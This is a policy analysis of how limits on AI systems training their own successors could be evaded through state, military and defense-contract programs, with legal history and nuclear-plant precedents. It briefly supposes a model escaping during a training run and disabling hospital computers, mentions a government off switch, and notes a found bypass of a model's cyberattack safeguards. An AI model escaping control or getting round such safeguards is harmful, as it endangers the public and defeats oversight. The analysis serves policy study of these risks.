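Party discipline can end a career over conduct unrelated to AI. The Institute of Physics bulletin reports that two senior executives at a state aviation supplier lost their Party posts and their jobs after hiding an incident from investigators. One had been too drunk to board a flight home from Frankfurt, and the other had pressed the crew to let the group on, which delayed the plane by 68 minutes. The director of a state laboratory who ignored an order to stop a training run would have good reason to fear the same punishment.

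Party control is potentially much stronger than the published rules. The leadership could order companies, universities and military institutes to stop letting AI systems autonomously train their successors, all at once, which no Chinese AI regulation could do. It could just as easily order them to speed up, and outsiders might not learn of either order.

Orders from above can also produce false reports. The same bulletin describes a manager at China Telecom's Hebei branch who demanded large revenue increases without finding out what the city offices could achieve. Some of the offices then faked their results. An AI laboratory under similar pressure might report that people were approving each step when they were not.

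### What a limit on the same pattern would miss

If China modeled a limit on autonomous successor training on the Interim Measures, it would apply only to companies that offer AI services to the public. The developer in the example could continue its in-house run, and state and military laboratories could continue theirs.

Such a limit would push very little research into state programs, because it would stop very little research at companies. R in the leakage formula would be close to zero. The engineers and chips would stay at the companies, and most of the danger would remain there too.

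A limit modeled on the ethics measures would reach further, covering in-house research at companies and civilian state laboratories, but it might leave the military to supervise itself. Research could then shift to military institutes, which could legally take up the work that companies had to give up.

As in other countries, a limit would cover both companies and the state only if it applied to training and explicitly included the armed forces. The planning official who promised faster work on a comprehensive law also promised safety standards and ethical norms for AI's "full life cycle", Caixin reports. That phrase should include development before release, but a development standard can still let companies approve their own training runs, and the official did not mention the military.

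## Defense contracts as a way around civilian limits

If a limit on companies exempted defense work, a company that wanted to continue autonomous successor training could look for a military contract. It could use the same engineers and chips for that work as for a commercial training run. A government can sign a contract much faster than it can build a laboratory or take over a company. How much research could move into defense contracts depends on what the military will pay for, what terms it can impose and how the law defines defense work.

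### Contract forms and ownership

Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, compares the two legal frameworks through which the Pentagon buys AI. Ordinary procurement follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long rulebook on how agencies choose suppliers, set prices and audit costs. An "other transaction" is an agreement exempt from most of those rules, so the two sides can negotiate almost every term. Congress lets the Pentagon use other transactions for research, prototypes and production after a successful prototype.

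Bowne surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI firms, who considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. They preferred flexible agreements that they could negotiate quickly and revise later. Bowne therefore recommends that Congress widen the Pentagon's authority to use other transactions. This is sensible advice for a military that wants better software, but the wider authority would also make it easier to set up a research contract soon after a limit took effect. If the limit appeared only in the procurement rules, it would not apply to other transactions.

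Under either kind of contract, the company usually owns what it develops and the government receives a licence to use it. In ordinary defense procurement, the licence for custom software depends on who paid for the development. The government gets almost unlimited rights if it paid for everything, a licence for government purposes if both sides paid, and much narrower rights if the company paid. Commercial software normally comes with the company's standard licence. Under an other transaction agreement, the parties can negotiate different terms. The software rules predate large language models, and it is not obvious how they apply to model weights.

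After the contract ends, the military can continue the research in its own laboratory if it has a copy of the weights and the right to modify them. If the company keeps the weights, it may be able to build its next commercial product from a model it could not legally have trained for commercial customers.

### Where the training runs and who can inspect it

The company could train the model in its own data center, in a part of a commercial cloud set aside for classified work, or on government machines. If the work is classified, even the government evaluators that the SAFE AI draft would place inside companies might have no right to enter the room or know about the project. The company might also become more secretive about its public models if the same engineers worked on them and on the classified project.

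*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 policy paper that doesn't name its issuer, points out that the Pentagon's Defense Contract Management Agency stations staff inside weapons factories while the work is going on. These inspectors work for the customer and mainly check that the company delivers what the contract requires. If the contract requires a model that trains its successor without human approval, a company that removes the human approvals is complying with the contract.

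### Buying access and paying for a successor

Military contracts for access to a finished model create little new frontier research, because the company would have trained the model anyway. A military laboratory could still use the model to do its own research. When a military pays a company to train a successor, it funds a model that would not otherwise exist.

Some defense contracts call for adapting an existing model, which involves some training, but much less than building a more capable one. In June 2025, for example, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that refuse fewer requests involving classified material.

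In June and July 2025, the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI awards worth up to $200 million each. It described OpenAI's award as a prototype other transaction to develop "frontier AI capabilities" for both warfighting and office work, and initially committed just under $2 million to it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* puts the Pentagon's total 2025 spending on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence operations at nearly $200 million, about a quarter of the four awards' combined maximum.

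In February 2026 xAI and OpenAI also agreed to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI's stated terms of access were that its models would run only in the cloud and that it would keep control of its own safety systems.

None of these public descriptions mentions paying a company to train a successor model. The phrase "frontier AI capabilities" is broad enough to include it, and a classified contract could pay for it without leaving a public record. But the sums are small for frontier research. Even a full $200 million award is only a fifth of the AI spending that would trigger the stricter duties in the July FRONTIER Act. The Pentagon would probably have to spend far more than it did in 2025 to replace the research that a strict limit removed from even one leading company.

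### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The military began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

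Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Hegseth told the department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on February 26. In early March the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk and ordered its own staff to remove Claude within 180 days. It was the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

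The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Department of War canceled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in business, possibly many times the ceiling of its 2025 award. It also pointed out that the department was still requiring it to supply Claude for up to six months, even though the department considered the product a danger.

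Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had issued its two designations under different laws. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a federal judge in California set aside one designation on August 27, calling it "unlawful retaliation". On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the 2018 law behind it covers any supplier that can manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the supplier's motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law required deliberate subversion and did not cover a company that openly enforced its terms.

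On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the petition was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said after an earlier ruling that military authority belongs to the President and the department, "not a tech company", as CGTN (2026) reported. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges that a government can decline to buy a model it doesn't like, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic could refuse the term, and the department did not force it to sign. But the department could make refusal very expensive, and it had other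 suppliers. Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would know it risked the same designation if it resisted.

The dispute was about how the military uses finished models, but the same conflict could arise over research. If a company's terms prohibited customers from using its models to train successors autonomously, the department could demand that the company remove this as another restriction on lawful use. If Congress outlawed such training and applied the law to contractors, a company could refuse to do it for the Pentagon without relying on its own terms. An exemption for defense work would make the training lawful again and leave the company as exposed to the department's demands as Anthropic was.

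The appeals court's reasoning also suggests why a military might want to move from buying access to a model to paying for the training of its successors, even if Congress never passes a limit. The department complained, among other things, that Anthropic could alter the model's weights and safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". The court answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't use old versions forever. A customer with this worry might ask for a role in training the next version, or for its own copy of the weights.

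### Who pays if something goes wrong

Suppose a model escapes during the contract run and shuts down the computers of several hospitals. The patients' families sue the company. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine who drowned because he couldn't open the escape hatch of his helicopter, the Supreme Court held that a military supplier can avoid liability under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

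- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

This rule, the government contractor defense, is hard to apply to AI. Engineers can specify the size and strength of a hatch, but nobody can specify in advance everything a trained model will do. A contract that only asked for the best research agent the company could train would probably not count as precise. The company would have a better argument if the department had approved a detailed training plan, including tests and safeguards, and the company had followed it.

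The duty to warn covers only dangers the supplier actually knows about, so a company that never tested whether its model could escape would have nothing to report. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* objects that legal protections for traditional weapons can shield AI companies even from liability for risks they should have foreseen.

The government can also promise to pay a contractor's losses. A 1958 law, Public Law 85-804, allows this for unusually hazardous risks when it would help national defense, and another statute covers military research contracts. The promise usually excludes willful misconduct by the company's senior managers. For the families, indemnity is much better than the contractor defense, because someone still pays them. The two have a similar effect on the company's incentive to be careful. If an autonomous run has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in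 damage, a company that must pay for the damage has a financial reason to spend up to $100 million, the expected cost, on removing the danger. If the government bears the whole cost, that reason disappears, though the company would still care about its reputation and its staff's safety.

The two protections could make exempt work more attractive to companies and also less careful, which would raise both L and h in the leakage formula. Neither protection would let a company break a federal limit.

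*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that defense contractors disclose known risks, gaps in their testing and serious incidents to the government. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks, recklessly ignored warning signs or misrepresented their systems could face civil liability and penalties. This would help, but it would not fully address the problem the paper identifies, because it would not clearly cover a company that carelessly failed to foresee a danger. The rules also focus on AI used in high-risk military missions, which would be independently tested before deployment. A separate proposal to place federal examiners inside the leading companies would do more about training, because the examiners would review safeguards while companies were still building the models.

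### Calling general research defense work

A company could plausibly describe much of its ordinary research as useful to the military. For example, armies need code, and a better training method improves a model's ability to write it. The law on prototypes would exclude little of this research, since it requires only that the work be directly relevant to military effectiveness or to systems that the armed forces use or plan to acquire. Defense accounting rules go further by letting some contractors charge part of their own research to the government if it is of "potential interest" to the department. The qualifying purposes include technology with both civilian and military uses.

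The Pentagon would have to go along with the label, but it might have good reason to. A small contribution could keep a supplier's research going and bring the military better models at little expense. How much research such a contribution could exempt depends on the share of a project that the law requires the state to pay:

exempt research = state payment ÷ smallest share the state must pay

The amount of research that a $100 million defense contract exempts from civilian limits depends on the share of the cost the state must pay. If the state must pay all of it, the contract exempts $100 million of research. If it must pay half, the contract exempts $200 million. The law on "other transactions" for research would produce roughly that result, since it calls for companies to match the government's money where practicable. If 2% is enough, the contract exempts $5 billion, and a leading company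 could put most of its research under it.

If a loose exemption let developers continue restricted research under defense contracts, the leakage rate would be close to 100%, even if the government built no laboratories of its own. The limit would then hardly reduce research, and any extra danger from secrecy or weaker liability would make matters worse than before. For example, if all 80 units of restricted research continued and each was 20% more dangerous, the net reduction would be 80 × (1 − 1.2), or −16, which means the limit would have increased the total danger.

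A purpose test can't prevent this, because the same research serves both purposes. A better clause would ignore purpose and describe the activity, for example:

> This limit applies to any company that carries out covered research, including as a subcontractor, regardless of who pays for the research, who will use the resulting model, or where the computing takes place. No government contract or other agreement waives it.

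The reference to subcontractors is needed because companies often supply the military through other firms. Claude entered federal contracting in 2024, but Anthropic did not get its first direct Pentagon contract until 2025, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The phrase "other agreement" covers other transactions.

One definition in the July U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act counts a company's spending on AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for it. A company therefore could not reduce the total by moving a project from its commercial budget to its defense budget. The definition only measures a developer's size, but a limit could use the same list to define the research it covers.

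Congress might still want to exempt some defense projects. It could require a separate waiver for each one, with an expiry date and approval by a civilian regulator whose staff had security clearances. Each waiver could require the federal government to pay the project's full cost, and could bar the company from using the resulting weights or methods in commercial products. That ban would be hard to enforce because engineers would remember what they had learned, but the company could keep the project's staff away from its other models for a set period.

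Someone would also have to be willing to enforce the clause against a company that the Pentagon wanted to protect. Under the July text, fines run up to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting 200 days could cost a company as much as one of the 2025 awards was worth. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the U.S. Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in could seek these fines. The U.S. Attorney General serves the same President as the Secretary of War and might prefer not to sue. A state attorney general would be more independent, but would first have to find out that the classified project existed.

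## Whether a government could take over or replace the companies' research

A government that could not get the research it wanted through contracts would have to build its own program or take over a company's. Automated AI research needs chips to run the agents and their experiments, money, people to direct the work, and the weights of a model good enough to do the research. The US government has some of each, but far less of most of them than the leading companies have.

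### Computing power, money and people

Three Energy Department supercomputers, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, can each do more than a billion billion calculations a second. Together they draw about 93 megawatts (MW) of electricity. Power use is a rough but useful way to compare machines with different chips. In October 2025, Anthropic announced a deal with Google for up to a million AI chips, meant to add more than 1,000 MW of capacity in 2026. The same month, the Energy Department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory.

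In *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, Burt (2026) puts the Department of Energy's main AI program, the Genesis Mission, at $5 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, forecast in February 2026 that it would spend $175 billion to $185 billion that year on data centers and other capital investment.

| Resource | US government | One company | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
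| Electricity for computing | 93 MW | Over 1,000 MW (Anthropic's expansion) | Over 10 to 1 |
| Chips in a planned expansion | 100,000 | Up to 1 million (Anthropic) | Up to 10 to 1 |
| Spending | $5 billion | $175–185 billion (Alphabet) | At least 35 to 1 |

These ratios are approximate. Alphabet's spending also covers search and cloud services, while the Genesis money funds work on fusion and materials. The three supercomputers have older chips that do less AI work per watt, and they spend much of their time simulating physics and nuclear weapons.

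The first ratio caps how much research the government could absorb on its own machines. Suppose a limit stopped research that used 1,000 MW of company chips. If the government used all three supercomputers for that research, it could replace at most about 9% of the lost work (93 ÷ 1,000). A much higher leakage rate would require new government machines or the use of the companies' chips.

Staff would be another constraint. The 17 national laboratories employ tens of thousands of people, many of them already cleared for nuclear weapons work, but probably few have trained a frontier model. The companies' engineers have that experience, but a top-secret clearance can take more than six months and normally requires citizenship. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes foreign talent as key to AI's development, so a program that admitted only cleared citizens would lose some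 of the best people. No public data show how many frontier AI researchers have clearances.

The government is better placed to obtain model weights. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at the three nuclear weapons laboratories. But such a copy soon falls behind the company's newest model, and hosting it does not give the laboratories the right to train a successor from it.

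### The Genesis Mission

The White House launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to double American scientific productivity with AI within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). More than a dozen federal agencies now take part. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. Despite that title, most of the mission applies AI to other sciences. For instance, Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects in areas such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026).

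The mission also depends on the companies it would have to replace. Its agents run on "the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry", according to *Genesis Mission Models Team*, an April 2026 fact sheet from the Department of Energy. In October, 11 companies promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). That is nearly half the mission's $5 billion cost, and credits generally buy time on machines that someone else controls. The same day, the department announced $159 million in new project awards (Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*), which is less than the ceiling on the Pentagon's 2025 award to a single AI company.

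Genesis-Science-1, which the Department of Energy announced in the summer of 2026, is the closest known thing to a government effort to train its own general model. Arcee, a private company, will find the computing power, prepare the data and train the model, according to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026). Government scientists will supply research tasks and judge the results. The department's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains that laboratories may need to run a model on their own machines, keep one version for years and avoid depending permanently on a company's service.

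Arcee's largest earlier model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Arcee has reported that the model uses about 13 billion of them at a time and learned from 17 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × (13 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (17 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

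That is about one seventy-fifth of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which South Korea's duties for developers begin. Genesis-Science-1 may be larger, but nothing in the announcements suggests it would compete with the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The project could still give the laboratories skills relevant to automating AI research. The model will practice on old code, conflicting records and half-finished simulations, and it will have to decide which test to run next and recover when a tool fails. An agent that does AI research needs the same abilities. For now, people will approve the model's decisions on safety, security, publication and the use of resources.

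A secret program could be more ambitious. AIP reports that one week after the mission began, the agency that runs the nuclear weapons laboratories asked for information on "transformational AI capabilities for national security". But a program as large as a leading company's would need hundreds of thousands of chips and the electricity output of a large power station. Chip suppliers and utilities would notice the demand, even if they did not know what the machines were for.

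### What the law would let a president take

Since the companies have most of the resources, a government that wanted to move quickly would look for a way to control the companies. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, and require companies to accept government orders and fill them first. The President might use it to make a cloud company run a weapons laboratory's research agents before commercial customers' jobs.

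It is less clear that the President could use the Defense Production Act to obtain a company's model weights. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject an order for something it does not supply, and a developer that only rents out access to its models could argue that it does not supply weights or custom successor models. Congress let the Act's original power to requisition property lapse in 1953, and most of the remaining powers expire unless Congress renews them.

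Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the President order goods for the armed forces. If the owner of a plant refuses to supply them, the President can seize the plant and pay fair compensation. But Congress must first authorize the purchase, and the law covers "articles or materials" from a plant, mine or other facility. A court would have to decide whether a trained model fits that description.

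A president has a weak legal claim to seize private companies without a statute. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither the Constitution nor Congress had given him that power. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of the two statutes that allowed seizures. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action and weakest when he acts against its will.

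The steel companies got their mills back, but 55 days passed between the seizure order and the ruling. In that time, a government holding an AI company could copy its weights, code and research records. Even if a court then ordered officials to delete the copies, they would keep what they had learned about how the company trained its models.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, normally the market value. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, 76 times the $5 billion for Genesis. Copying the weights might cost less than buying the company, but the government would probably still have to pay, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under this clause. Owners usually have to sue for compensation afterwards, so the requirement to pay would not necessarily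 slow a takeover.

Secrecy powers would let the government restrict research without acquiring it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can forbid an inventor to publish an invention that a defense agency considers dangerous. This power mainly affects people who apply for patents, so an AI company could largely avoid it by keeping a training method as a trade secret. Ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which excludes research that a company pays for itself.

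Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen with no government connection. Congress could pass a similar law for methods that let AI systems train their successors autonomously. Staff without clearances would then have to stop doing this research, and companies might have to move it into secure buildings. But AI researchers around the world already know many of the methods, and a ban on discussing them would face a free speech challenge. In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act to block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after about six months because others had published similar material.

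### Eighteen days in June 2026

The government's most dramatic intervention so far relied on export controls. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government vetting of advanced models for up to a month before release. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

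Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary about it. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model and that the company refused.

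At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The rule applied even inside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, it turned both models off for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison, whose script tested his access once a minute, recorded the first failure at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived (Willison 2026).

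The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it now needs an export licence. The department had often used such notices to stop sales of chip technology to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this notice's breadth unprecedented.

The letter's legal basis was doubtful. One rule the department cited concerns military intelligence users from listed countries such as Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals from everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether anything was exported. The rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but a person who sends Fable a question never sees its weights or code. The department could answer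 that foreign developers can extract some of Fable's abilities by training their own models on its answers. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein points out that this suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it. An Anthropic customer sued on June 23, but the dispute ended before a court could settle the question.

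The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. Sacks described it as helping to make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic answered in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play the problem down, but the government could have checked this specific claim.

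On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about misuse, dedicated research teams, and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

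The government thus gained control over a company's main product without owning a share in it. The letter could only prohibit things. It did not require Anthropic to train a model or hand over weights, and it left American staff free to use the models for research. But stopping a product that earns money gives officials bargaining power, and in less than three weeks the government had obtained promises of staff time and computing power. DW reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) questions how voluntary the government's "voluntary" reviews are after an episode like this.

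None of this was displacement, because Congress had not limited automated AI research and the promised resources were for testing and security research. But a government could use the same method to get a company to do other work for it, because if it can withhold a licence, it can also attach conditions to one.

### Control without ownership

Soft nationalization describes how such interventions could accumulate. The analysts who set out the idea define it as a range of policy levers that increase a government's control over an industry without requiring full ownership. They expect the US government to pull more of these levers as its security concerns grow, and to take full ownership only as a last resort. Their preliminary list has 13 groups:

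| Lever | A lighter use | A heavier use |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Regular data on operations | Officials based permanently at the company |
| Management | Government advisers | Government choice of executives |
| Joint projects | Single contracts | Merging teams into a federal agency |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | A ban on some research |
| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | The state as sole distributor |
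| Uses | Reports on how people use models | The state decides all uses |
| Computing | Reports on chips | State ownership of major clusters |
| Staff | Security clearances | State employment of key researchers |
| Research findings | Classifying some results | State ownership of inventions |
| Cybersecurity | Reports of break-ins | Government tests of defenses |
| Containment | Isolated test environments | A government off switch |
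| Shares | A minority stake | Buying the whole company |
| Profits | Special taxes | A cap on investors' returns |

The June letter used two of these forms of control, over customers and over staff, and the settlement strengthened oversight and joint projects. A limit on automated AI research would also give the government some control over development. To enforce it, the government would need to know which companies were closest to having AI systems train their successors autonomously, and officials who wanted that research for the military could use the same information to choose which company to target.

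The case against full nationalization is that it would be expensive and mostly unnecessary. Some of the leading AI laboratories belong to companies worth more than a trillion dollars and are hard to separate from those companies' other businesses. Competition has helped the United States stay ahead, and officials can get much of what they want by cheaper means. But if a president and Congress believed that superintelligence would decide the next war, they might accept the expense and change the law within weeks.

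### Building, copying and seizing

A government that started from scratch would need the longest. In 2024 xAI installed its first 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days, which shows how quickly a company can build when it hurries. A government would also have to get money from Congress, hire staff and get them security clearances, and then spend months training a model. A year or two would be quick, and the companies would keep improving in the meantime unless a limit held them back.

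Copying an existing model is much faster. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes, which would take about 53 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits a second. The state would also want the training code, the data and the records of failed experiments, and it would need suitable chips. If the company cooperated and rented out its machines, a government team might be doing useful research within weeks.

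A president's seizure of a company could take effect in a day, but the research might not continue. Courts could intervene within weeks. Engineers who opposed the seizure could resign, and the Constitution forbids the government to force them to work. The government might then have excellent models but too few people who knew how to improve them.

Automation would weaken that obstacle. Suppose a research program would need 1,000 people without AI, and AI fully takes over a share *a* of the work:

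people needed = 1,000 × (1 − *a*)

If AI does 26% of the research, the program still needs 740 people. At 90% it needs 100, and at 99% only 10. The 26% figure is Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research that Claude led in August. It includes work that people still supervised, so AI would currently reduce the staff needed by less than 26%. A takeover now would need hundreds of willing specialists. If company leaders are right to expect full automation by 2028, a few dozen people with clearances might be enough within two years, and resignations would matter much less.

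The need for chips would not fall in the same way, because the agents that replace people need chips too. Computing power would then be the state's main obstacle, and a limit on companies could remove that obstacle by leaving their chips idle. Agencies could rent those chips, or the President could allocate them under the Defense Production Act, and the ceiling of about 9% would no longer apply. To prevent this, the limit would also have to cover research that commercial data centers run for the government.

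## How nuclear weapons plants escaped civilian safety and environmental law

Nuclear weapons production is the longest-running American example of a state security program that regulated itself. After 1974, companies needed a licence from an independent regulator to run a civilian reactor, while the agency that made the weapons oversaw its own plants. The exemption caused harm, but it did not draw work away from private companies.

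### One agency as producer and regulator

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned the wartime bomb project into a peacetime government monopoly. The new Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over the laboratories and factories in January 1947. Companies could run the plants under contract, but the government owned the plutonium and enriched uranium. The commission wrote the safety rules for its own plants and judged whether it had followed them.

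The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and operate reactors under licences from the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission was now promoting nuclear power, regulating the companies that sold it and making bombs. Critics complained that one agency could not both promote an industry and regulate it, so Congress split the commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the licensing of civilian plants. The weapons work went to a separate agency, which became part of the new Energy Department in 1977, and Congress gave that agency no outside safety regulator.

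The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects most American workplaces, but its founding law exempts those where another federal agency uses its own safety powers. According to *Clear Strategy on External Regulation Needed for Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (1998), a report by Congress's auditing office, the GAO, the Energy Department was the only federal agency whose facilities were essentially exempt from regulation by both OSHA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The GAO traced both exemptions to national security concerns.

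In 1976 the Supreme Court created another gap by ruling that the Clean Water Act did not cover radioactive materials already regulated under the Atomic Energy Act. The case concerned two Colorado facilities, a civilian reactor and the Rocky Flats weapons plant near Denver. The NRC still regulated the reactor, but the only regulator of Rocky Flats was the agency that owned it.

### The damage at Rocky Flats and Hanford

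Rocky Flats made plutonium "triggers", the cores that start a nuclear explosion. Private companies ran it throughout, first Dow Chemical, then, from 1975, Rockwell International. According to the Department of Energy's *Rocky Flats History*, the government reimbursed their costs, added a profit based on subjective ratings of their performance, and protected them from most financial risks. In 1959 drums of radioactive waste were found leaking onto an open field. Nobody admitted this publicly until 1970, when wind was spreading contaminated soil across the Denver area.

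Outside enforcement was weak even in the 1980s. In December 1988 the plant agreed to pay a $47,500 civil penalty for leaking transformers and badly stored toxic chemicals. It was the largest any federal facility had ever faced, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Fines Own A-Plant $47,500 for Toxic Waste*.

On June 6, 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raided the plant. Plutonium production stopped and never resumed. In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten counts of mishandling toxic waste, five of them felonies, and agreed to pay $18.5 million. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant*, a congressional subcommittee calculated that this was $4 million less than Rockwell earned from running the plant in 1987–89, while it was breaking the law. The subcommittee also found that for much of Rockwell's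 time there, the Energy Department had the equivalent of two full-time staff overseeing the plant's environmental record.

Prosecutors could not prove the most dramatic allegations, such as secret burning of waste at night, partly because few employees cooperated. They also said that none of the admitted violations had put people outside the plant in imminent danger. But they had evidence of worker safety violations that they could not use, because OSHA's rules did not apply to the plant and the Energy Department had not properly written its own.

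The Department of Energy and its contractor finished a ten-year, $7 billion cleanup of Rocky Flats in 2005. Some plutonium remains in the soil, and the department expects to monitor the site forever. Hanford, in Washington State, is a much larger cleanup. It made plutonium for four decades and still has more than 50 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste in 177 underground tanks. In March 2026 GAO estimated that the government could save up to $210 billion by mixing some of this waste with a cement-like grout instead of using the planned treatment.

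The Energy Department's nationwide cleanup liability was $538.6 billion on September 30, 2025, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Note 14. Environmental and Disposal Liabilities* (2026). That figure excludes places that nobody yet has a workable method for cleaning up. The department's cleanup office has separately estimated that its work could cost $641 billion to $840 billion and last until 2100, GAO reports. Auditors qualified their opinion of the department's 2025 accounts because of the estimates for Hanford and three other parts of the program, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Financial Statement Audit*.

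The exemption explains only part of this cleanup cost. Much of the contamination dates from before 1976, when Congress passed the first general hazardous-waste law, and private chemical companies also polluted heavily in those earlier years. Making plutonium for bombs also produces very dirty waste, whoever regulates it. The fairest test of the exemption is therefore the period after 1976, when private companies had to follow the new law and the Energy Department maintained that its weapons plants did not.

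The weapons plants did guard against some hazards. In 1987 the National Academy of Sciences found that the contractors running the government's production reactors were at least ten times better than American industry as a whole at avoiding lost workdays from injuries. Unlike polluted groundwater, an injured worker holds up production. LegiStorm's *Safety and Health Oversight at DOE Defense Nuclear Facilities* (1994) summarizes GAO testimony that safety, health and environmental concerns had often come second to making weapons, which department officials acknowledged. A self-regulating AI program might likewise guard its model weights well, because losing them would help an enemy, but neglect dangers that did not slow its research.

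### How courts and Congress narrowed the exemption

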